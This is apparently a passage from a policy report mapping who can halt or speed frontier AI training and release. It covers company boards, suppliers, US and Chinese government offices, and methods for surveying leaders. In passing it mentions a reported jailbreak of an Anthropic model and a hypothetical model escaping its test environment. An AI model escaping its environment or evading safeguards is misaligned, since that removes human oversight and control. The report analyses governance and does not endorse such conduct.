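### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its greatest formal power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. The company had a different structure then, but a nonprofit board already controlled it.

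The board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Dismissing Altman took four votes, so if he and Brockman opposed it, all four other members had to support it, and they did. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but neither it nor OpenAI's other employees had a seat on the board or a vote.

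Microsoft had the data centres that ran OpenAI's technology and a licence to use it. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman a new research laboratory and made it known that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. They included Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

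The directors struggled to find a replacement who would hold the company together. Their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, sided with the staff. The directors approached Amodei about taking the job and merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. They then appointed Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch, but the staff still threatened to walk out.

Nobody overrode the board's legal authority. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could have kept refusing to reinstate Altman even after Sutskever changed his mind, but they would probably have governed a company with very few people left in it. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff was crucial because it made their threat to quit easy to carry out. Without it, hundreds of people would have had to find new jobs separately and give up the models they had been working on. Microsoft couldn't have done much without the staff, since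 its licence gave it existing technology but not the people who could build the next model. The board also gave employees no detailed reason to take its side.

The directors still won some concessions in return for giving way. Altman returned as chief executive without his board seat, which he regained the following March. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him. Altman also accepted an independent investigation, which found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to his dismissal.

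Given that finding, the case is strong evidence that a united staff with other jobs to go to can reverse a board's choice of leader. It is weaker evidence of how staff would respond if a board halted a release and published alarming test results, because some employees might then support the halt. If Anthropic's trust ever had Amodei dismissed, its directors could face a similar revolt. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees could also overrule the trust by voting.

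### Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together have just over half of the votes, so they can replace the board if they agree. Sundar Pichai runs both Alphabet and Google. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google in 2014 and became chief executive of Google DeepMind when Google merged its two main AI laboratories in 2023.

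The head of DeepMind has strong influence over what the laboratory trains, but Alphabet can overrule that person. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly so that a single company would not control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without granting one. This is a good test of the kind recommended earlier, because DeepMind's founders badly wanted more independence, had unusually valuable skills and still failed to get it. Whoever leads the laboratory today would face the same limit if Pichai opposed a decision.

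At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive. Webull, a trading platform, puts his share of the votes at about 60%. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to give every share one vote, but he has voted down each one. Meta's directors can advise him, and they have legal duties to the company, but he can replace any of them. If he decided to publish the weights of a dangerous model, nobody inside Meta could reliably stop him.

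Elon Musk is chief executive of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. Like Zuckerberg, he has shares with extra votes. About half of xAI's twelve founders had left by the time of the merger, but Musk did not visibly lose any control.

A company where only one person holds a veto can quickly slow down or speed up. Zuckerberg could cancel a training run without persuading a trust, a foundation or a second founder. If the leaders whom nobody can overrule should be assessed most carefully, his beliefs and Musk's matter even more than Amodei's or Altman's.

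### Chinese developers

Outsiders know less about how Chinese companies make these decisions. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and co-founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for DeepSeek's early work. Chinese company records from early 2025 showed that he controlled about 84% of DeepSeek, on paper a larger majority than Zuckerberg's, and the company had no outside investors at that time.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has depended more on outside investors. Yang Zhilin and his partners founded it in 2023, and Alibaba disclosed the following year that it held about 36% of the company. Later investment rounds have probably reduced that share. Investors in young companies often negotiate the right to block a sale or a new issue of shares, but the terms of Moonshot's agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether Alibaba has any such right.

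Alibaba also develops the Qwen models. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, can nominate a majority of the company's directors, which lets the managers keep control while outsiders own most of the shares. Joe Tsai became chairman and Eddie Wu chief executive in 2023. As a listed company, Alibaba publishes much more about its board than DeepSeek, but it doesn't explain in its reports who approves a training run.

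The Communist Party also has influence over Chinese companies that share registers don't show. Chinese law requires companies to let Party members organise at work, and many large private companies have a Party committee. State bodies also hold small stakes known as "golden shares", often about 1%, in some technology businesses, including an Alibaba media subsidiary. These stakes can come with a board seat. Officials can use a committee or a golden share to learn about a decision and object to it, but the existence of either doesn't prove that they approve each new model.

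Past interventions are better evidence of the Chinese government's power over companies than board seats are. In November 2020, regulators halted the flotation of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. They did not need a seat on Ant's board to do this. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation the previous month.

A case closer to AI suggests that official influence has limits. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of Nvidia's. The newspaper said that training on the Huawei chips failed and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training. If the report is right, officials influenced how DeepSeek trained the model and delayed it, but did not insist on Huawei chips once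 the problems became clear.

Founders therefore seem to run these companies day to day, but officials can overrule them on important enough matters. It is not publicly known which official would do so, or how often it happens in private. Counting only Liang or Yang as a decision-maker would leave out people with more power, but there is not enough evidence to treat every Chinese release as a choice by the state.

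### Suppliers of chips, computing and money

American companies depend on outsiders too, mostly for computing power. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. TSMC also makes the AI chips that Google, Amazon and AMD design, so more of the industry depends on it than on Nvidia. Google can train its models on its own chips if Nvidia refuses to sell, but it would struggle to replace TSMC.

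Suppliers are increasingly also owners and lenders. Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a TSMC subsidiary when it went public (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon then owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4% (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). They have no general vote, so any leverage they have must come from their contracts.

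Those contracts could matter a lot in a slowdown. In October, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic delayed a model and missed a target, it might lose money it had planned to spend on computing. AMD likewise agreed to invest in stages as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to pay the rent on it, and now owns Anthropic shares. Zinner cautions that these rights don't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

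Anthropic's total financial commitments may restrict it more than any single supplier does. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Zinner puts all of Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Anthropic would still owe this money if it paused training. It could probably afford to pause for a year, because it kept about $117 billion from the share sales, enough to cover that year's bills, and could keep selling its existing models. For a much longer pause, it might need its suppliers to renegotiate.

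Microsoft would find it harder now than in 2023 to halt an OpenAI training run by withholding its data centres. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive cloud rights in OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI can now buy computing elsewhere, and it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon within a week. Fortune also reported that Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including any artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most valuable work) once an independent panel has verified it. Microsoft would therefore still be an obvious place for OpenAI staff to go in another crisis, because they could continue working with much of the same technology.

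Cloud companies have sometimes cut off a customer completely, as Amazon did in January 2021 to the social network Parler, which then went offline. They would lose far more revenue by cutting off an AI company that pays billions of dollars a year, and chip and cloud companies earn more as training runs grow. They have the power to slow frontier AI but usually a strong interest in speeding it up, so an assessor should expect them to use their contracts more readily to oppose a slowdown than to support one.

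### Senior researchers

Few people know how to train frontier models, and rival companies compete hard for them. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers pay packages reportedly worth more than $100 million to leave other companies. Some researchers leave to start their own companies. A group of former senior OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence.

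Staff have occasionally overturned a particular company decision, as well as a choice of leader. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Leaving is a poor way to slow the whole industry, however, because a researcher who resigns in protest and joins a rival takes her skills with her, and the rival may train its next model sooner. Staff have the most influence when many of them threaten to leave together over one decision that the company can easily reverse. Staff left xAI one at a time, which may partly explain why their departures did Musk so little harm.

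This leverage may also shrink. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and if AI systems take over more of the research, a company could keep working without many of its researchers. A walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened would then worry a chief executive much less.

### Veto holders by company

The table concerns a decision to train or release a frontier model. Formal veto holders have a legal right to stop the training or release, either directly or by replacing whoever refuses to stop it. Informal veto holders have no such right but could make it very hard to go ahead.

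| Company | Formal veto holders | Informal veto holders | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei; a majority of the board, four of whose seven members the trust elects | Senior researchers; computing suppliers, including Google, Amazon and Broadcom | Strong on votes, weak on who decides releases |
| OpenAI | Altman; the Safety and Security Committee, for releases; the foundation's board, through the company's directors | Staff acting together; Microsoft and other computing suppliers | Strong on formal rights; the 2023 crisis tested an older structure |
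| Alphabet | Pichai; the board; Page and Brin together | The head of Google DeepMind; senior researchers; TSMC | Strong on votes, moderate on practice |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Senior researchers; Nvidia and TSMC | Strong on votes, weak on internal decisions |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Nvidia and TSMC | Moderate |
| DeepSeek | Liang | State and Party officials; chip suppliers | Moderate on ownership in 2025, weak on the rest |
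| Moonshot | Yang and the board; possibly investors | State and Party officials; Alibaba | Weak |
| Alibaba | The chief executive; the board, most of whose members the Partnership can nominate | State and Party officials; chip suppliers | Strong on the board, weak on official influence |

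## Which government offices can speed up, slow or stop development

No published law in the United States or China clearly lets an official cancel a private company's training run. Officials in both countries have stronger powers over what a company needs before training, such as chips, and over what it does with the model afterwards. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used a power over trained models, and Anthropic took its two best models offline within hours.

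### The president and the White House

A US president can direct federal agencies by executive order, but only within the powers the Constitution and Congress provide. In 1952 the Supreme Court overturned President Truman's seizure of steel mills because no statute allowed it, and a company ordered to stop training would probably cite that case. The Defense Production Act comes closest to authorizing such an order. It lets the president prioritize defence contracts over others and allocate scarce materials, which could conceivably include chips. President Biden used it in 2023 only to make companies report their largest training runs.

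A president can speed development up more easily than slow it down. In July 2025 Trump told agencies to issue permits for data centres faster and to offer federal land for them, and no company had a reason to sue.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. It sets up a voluntary review and rules out a mandatory licence or preclearance, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*. Developers can submit a model for evaluation, which includes classified tests of its hacking ability. These tests determine whether it is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, helps set the threshold. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted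 partner gets it. Another law firm, A&O Shearman, notes that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

Officials finished the detailed plan by 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies that month. Three people familiar with the plan said it would not apply to models whose weights anyone can download (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Those models are less capable than the best closed ones, but the exemption is a serious gap because published weights cannot be recalled.

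*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right then asked the White House to publish the plan. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the plan was still secret on 10 September. Around the end of that month, six companies signed the White House Accord, a separate voluntary promise to police their own technology.

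The government may be using the review more forcefully than it admits. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, December 2026) reports that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". VandeHei doesn't name the models or the legal authority, so the claim is hard to check. If he is right, companies are treating a voluntary review as binding, and Anthropic's experience in June gave them good reason to.

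### The Commerce Department

The Commerce Department licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. It has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

At 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from accessing its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models without a licence. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

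The two sides disagree about whether the danger justified this. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's account, given by David Sacks. He said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. By 1 July it had lifted the controls altogether, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

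Commerce's legal argument was new. Exporters had relied on three Commerce advisory opinions for the view that using software remotely is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted Commerce already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the controls ended in less than three weeks, before the courts could settle the question.

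A court defeat might not remove Commerce's influence over training. Export law fits a company's model weights better than it fits remote access, and letting a foreign employee handle controlled technology can count as an export. A letter from Commerce about an unfinished model could therefore keep many of the company's researchers from working on it. That would slow the training run but not forbid it, because American citizens and permanent residents could keep working on the model.

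The decision to send the letter also involved few people. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none. But the president limits Lutnick's discretion. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and Commerce changed its rules the next month.

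Commerce also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 it reported finding DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than American ones. The centre relies on companies' cooperation and can't block a release, although Lutnick could send another letter in response to its results.

### Defence and intelligence agencies

The Pentagon is a large customer, and procurement law lets it exclude suppliers it considers a security risk. Early in 2026 it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes". The label was still in force in mid-June, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), and Anthropic was fighting it in court. A company with this label can lose contracts, including some with other defence suppliers, but the label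 doesn't stop it from training a model or selling it to the public.

The NSA has the best technical staff for judging a dangerous model but much less legal power over the companies that build one. It relied on expertise alone when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, a request the New York Times reported on 3 December, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency also wanted them to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

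No public statute lets the NSA forbid private mathematical research. The Invention Secrecy Act lets the government keep an invention secret, but it applies to patent applications. The agency faced a similar problem around 1980, when academics began to publish strong codes. This led to a voluntary arrangement in which researchers could send it papers before publication.

In their joint statement of 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to keep models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused. Three days later the NSA disputed that it was slowing AI (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

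The companies' response is weak evidence of the NSA's power. Like the soldier facing Bachrach and Baratz's sentry, both companies had their own reasons to act as they did, since criminals would want their findings. But an official request has more force when another department has recently shut down a company's best models, as Commerce did to Anthropic. Anthropic would think of that even if the NSA didn't mention it.

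### Congress and the states

Congress could settle most of these legal doubts. It has the power to regulate interstate commerce, so it could require a licence for every large training run or forbid agencies to require one. Either law would normally need a majority in the House, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Two-thirds of both chambers can override a veto. Because a bill can be blocked at so many points, the law tends to stay as it is, and Congress had not created a licensing system for frontier AI by December 2026.

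Individual members of Congress can do little more than persuade. On 18 June a bipartisan group in the House asked Commerce to explain its treatment of Anthropic and say whether rival companies should expect the same, as Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post. Hearings put somewhat more pressure on officials such as Kessler, who have to answer in public. A committee chair can also stop a bill by never scheduling a vote on it. Unlike most forms of agenda control, this leaves an obvious record.

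States can pass their own laws until Congress overrides them. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It gives the state no power to stop a training run or approve a release. The state attorney general's agreement with OpenAI goes further, but it rests on his supervision of charities, so he could not demand the same of Meta.

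The federal government may take some of this power away from the states. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft bill from June that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. Pillsbury also notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### China

The Communist Party sets policy in China, and the State Council, the government's cabinet, carries it out through ministries. Xi Jinping leads the Party and is president. He and six colleagues form the Politburo Standing Committee, the highest regular decision-making body. Below it, Party commissions coordinate the ministries. The two most relevant to AI are the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, and the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi chairs.

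The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) runs the second commission's daily work and regulates companies. Under 2023 rules, a company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must first pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The CAC can therefore block a release within China. The rules set conditions on training data for public services, but they exempt research and products not offered to the Chinese public. They don't give the CAC a clear way to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model.

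In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, influences the pace of AI through investment. It guides the construction of data centres and helps lead the national plan to spread AI through the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees industrial policy and standards, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Ministry of Commerce controls technology exports. In January 2026 it said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with those controls.

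These bodies have the same rank, so none can give orders to another. A new rule usually begins with a signal from the Party leadership, such as a Politburo meeting or a five-year plan. One ministry then drafts the rule and negotiates with the others, which may co-sign it. If they can't agree, the dispute goes up to a vice-premier, the State Council or a Party commission.

In April 2023, for example, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on chatbots that covered the development of public AI products as well as their use, and required their output to be true and accurate. Six other bodies, including the National Development and Reform Commission and the science and industry ministries, signed the final version in July. It exempted research and asked companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The ministries responsible for growth probably won those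 changes, although companies and academics had also objected to the draft.

A law takes longer because the State Council normally sends a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, which usually considers it three times. On 3 November 2026 the NDRC, China's planning agency, said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Such standards could cover training as well as release. The announcement is better evidence of what the NDRC wants than of what companies will have to do, because the NDRC can't pass a law. The State Council also listed a general AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024, but no such law followed.

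However, officials don't always wait for a law. When regulators halted Ant's stock market listing in 2020, they showed how quickly the state can act against a private company. If Xi wanted a training run stopped, the lack of a law would probably not protect the company running it.

### Other governments with leverage

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs a government licence to export these machines. The Netherlands has never let it ship its most advanced type to China, partly because of American pressure. This restriction slows Chinese development by limiting the supply of chips, but it takes years to have its full effect and can't stop a company from training AI on chips it already owns.

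Taiwan could act faster, since TSMC makes most of the chips that American companies train on. In June 2025 Taiwan added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to its list of buyers that need an export licence. It is unlikely to use the same power against American companies, because it depends on the United States for its defence.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It also has the unusual, explicit power to make the developer restrict or withdraw a model in the EU, which is a large market. The developer could still train the model elsewhere and sell it outside the EU.

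Britain has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release with the companies' consent, as it did with Fable 5, so it can warn a company but not overrule it.

### Whom to assess

The table gives each office's power over a company in its own country. "Persuade" means that the company may legally refuse.

| Office | Training run | Release |
|---|---|---|
| US president | Doubtful legal power to stop it | Can act through Commerce |
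| Commerce Department | Can slow it by restricting foreign staff | Has forced a withdrawal, on disputed legal grounds |
| Pentagon | Can withhold contracts | Can withhold contracts |
| NSA and the Commerce testing centre | Persuade | Persuade |
| Congress | Can ban or license it by law | Can ban or license it by law |
| California | Can require safety plans and incident reports | The same, plus the OpenAI agreement |
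| China's top leadership | Could stop it in practice | Could stop it in practice |
| CAC | No clear published power | Can block public services |
| NDRC | Can affect investment and computing | Little direct power |

In the United States, authority over AI is spread across departments because Congress gave them their powers for other purposes, such as keeping weapons technology from rivals, long before frontier AI existed. The office that best understands a dangerous model can't ban it. A different office has forced a model offline, though it was not set up to regulate AI. In China, the ministries that promote AI have to negotiate as equals with the regulator that restricts it.

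Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October, might bring the American offices together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump did not say what powers the group would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Clayton oversees the NSA, but he can't order Lutnick to send or withdraw a letter, so Trump has to decide if they disagree.

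An assessor should therefore start with Trump and Xi, the only people who can make all of their government's offices work toward the same goal. The next most important person depends on the decision. Lutnick matters most for withdrawing a model already on sale, and the NSA's director for holding one back before release. Wiles and Clayton may matter for almost any decision, because they influence what reaches the president. In Beijing, the head of the CAC matters for public release and the head of the NDRC for computing. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who reportedly runs the science and technology commission, matters when the ministries disagree.

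Trump could sign a non-binding deal with Xi without the Senate's consent, but a formal treaty between the United States and China would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 could defeat it if all 100 voted. For a treaty, the assessor would also have to assess the senators whose votes are most likely to decide the outcome, most of whom have no say over any AI company today.

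## Surveying and interviewing decision-makers

Asking decision-makers is the most direct way to learn what they think about the danger of AI. Since 2023, researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, forecasters and officials about it, but hardly anyone who could stop a training run.

### Why powerful people are hard to survey

Opinion polling methods are poorly suited to the leaders of frontier AI. Pollsters draw a random sample from a long list of people, and can usually replace a voter who refuses with another. But there are a few dozen of these leaders at most, and if Xi Jinping declines to answer, no one else can be surveyed in his place.

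Refusals can therefore make the results much less certain. Suppose an assessor invites 12 chief executives, five answer, and four of those five would accept a joint limit. Among all 12, the number who would accept could be anywhere from 4 to 11 (33% to 92%), because the seven who didn't answer might all refuse or all accept. Reporting 80% acceptance would hide this range. The usual margin of error doesn't help, because it measures the error from random sampling, and these five chose whether to answer.

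People who refuse may also differ from people who answer. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that, among 2,652 machine learning researchers contacted in 2019, those who replied had weaker citation records and were more likely to work at a university than those who did not. The most eminent researchers and those at companies were thus the hardest to reach. In the early 2010s, Bostrom and Müller wrote to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied. In their letter, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they warned that the results would reflect researchers' actual views only "if we get nearly everybody to express their opinion".

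Researchers also lack an agreed sampling frame, the list of everyone in the group under study. Most draw up their own, which favours people they already know. For a study of a single decision, the list of veto holders can serve as the frame, so readers can see who is missing from the sample.

Press officers and chiefs of staff decide which requests reach a leader. Paying ordinary experts makes them more likely to respond. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, and the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. That amount won't persuade a billionaire, but an introduction from someone she trusts might.

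Staff sometimes answer surveys in place of the officials they work for. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of the congressional aides surveyed wanted a combination of federal and state AI rules. Aides draft much of the law, so their opinions matter, but their average age is 27 and they don't vote on bills. An aide may also know how a senator will vote on chip exports without knowing whether the senator worries about extinction.

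Even a leader who answers personally may write as if the answers will be published. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, Amodei has had to consider how shareholders and courts would read any probability he gives. Anonymity helps ordinary employees, and 267 of the first 1,134 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names. It protects a chief executive much less, because even a short description such as "the head of a frontier company who used to run a start-up incubator" identifies Sam Altman.

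### Interviews

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks everyone the same core questions but follows up differently depending on the answers. This suits a small group because it yields people's reasons as well as their positions. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) used this method in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, with 14 core questions and interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so earlier, but all 11 were research scientists rather than executives.

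The interviewers often asked participants what evidence would change their minds. This question is especially useful with leaders, who probably have a prepared answer about the danger itself but not about this. The answer can also be checked later. If a chief executive says she would slow down after a model escaped from its test environment, and a model later escapes, the assessor can see whether she slows down.

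At the end of each interview, Field and colleagues asked for the names of other people to approach. This method, called snowball sampling, gets past gatekeepers because each new request comes with a recommendation. But people recommend their friends, who tend to agree with them. Field and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for people who might disagree or have a different angle, and they found 15 of their 25 participants through published papers and conference workshops instead. An assessor of AI leaders could start a separate chain of referrals in each company and government, and make sure that some begin with people who reject a slowdown.

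A single interview shows what one person was willing to say, so the assessor has to check it against others. One frontier company researcher told Field and colleagues that his company's leaders knew of worries about recursive self-improvement and raised them unprompted. Another said that people at the top encouraged such discussions. The two accounts support each other, but both come from employees, and neither shows what the leaders concluded. More sceptical participants pointed out that frontier companies gain from exaggerating what their systems can do.

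Accounts of events are easier to check than accounts of attitudes. An interviewer can ask a chief executive when he last delayed a model over a safety concern, who raised the concern and how long the delay lasted, rather than whether he takes safety seriously. She can then put the same questions separately to the head of research and to someone who has left the company, and compare their answers with dated documents. Two people who heard the story from the same colleague count as one source. If the accounts still conflict, she should report them all, along with what each person stands to gain.

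Field and colleagues let participants review their quotations before publication, and leaders will probably insist on this too. An assessor can reasonably agree in exchange for an interview, as long as they tell readers about the arrangement, since a leader may use the review to remove the most revealing sentence.

### Surveys of researchers and experts

The largest survey of AI researchers is now mainly of historical interest. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues, most of them at the research group AI Impacts, emailed everyone they could find who had published at six leading venues the year before. They reached 18,459 working addresses and got 2,778 responses (15%). They described the subject vaguely in the invitations to avoid attracting only worried people.

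Each participant in the survey was randomly given one of three questions about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". With no deadline, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. With a limit of 100 years, the median was also 5%. The third version was only about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control AI, and its median was 10%. This is higher than the median for the first version, even though loss of control is just one way AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more probable than the total. No one contradicted themselves, since each person answered only one version, but the median may have been higher because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

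Wording also affected the dates participants gave. Those asked for the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when they first saw example odds of other rare events. An assessor who compares two leaders' probabilities should therefore check that both answered the same question.

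In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what AI companies should do, rather than asking them for probabilities. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 experts, chosen for their knowledge of the field, and 51 replied, including 25 from AI companies. Participants rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and agreed with nearly all of them. Support for pausing development after detecting dangerous capabilities averaged 1.6 overall, with 1.4 among company staff and 1.9 among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

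Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statement on pausing raised agreement. The statement didn't specify how long the pause would last or what rivals would do meanwhile. Support was weakest for telling other companies before deploying a powerful model, at 0.4, and nearly 29% of participants neither agreed nor disagreed. Telling other companies is a small step compared with a joint pause, so the high score for pausing is poor evidence that companies would cooperate.

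In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who work on extinction-level risks, surveyed the attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers publicly. Their estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34.1%. One critic objected that the organisers invited people partly because they already shared a set of views, sent them memos arguing for some of those views, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders of the field. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety. A defender of the survey agreed that the event selected for such views, but said that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

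The reply addresses the memos but not the more important complaint, that people who have made a career of preventing extinction naturally think it more likely than their colleagues do. The 25% therefore describes that group and is a poor benchmark for anyone else. Participants also understood the question in different ways. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they did not think would necessarily make the future bad.

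The Forecasting Research Institute runs a broader panel that includes more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June. One question concerned a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid.

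Splitting the question this way helps in assessing leaders, because a low estimate can come from either of two beliefs. A chief executive might think that powerful AI is safe, or that it is dangerous but decades away. New test results could quickly change the second belief without affecting the first.

Surveys also define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Its panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The study counted as a catastrophe, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which a severe hurricane can cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is about 800 million deaths, which helps explain why its figures sound far less alarming.

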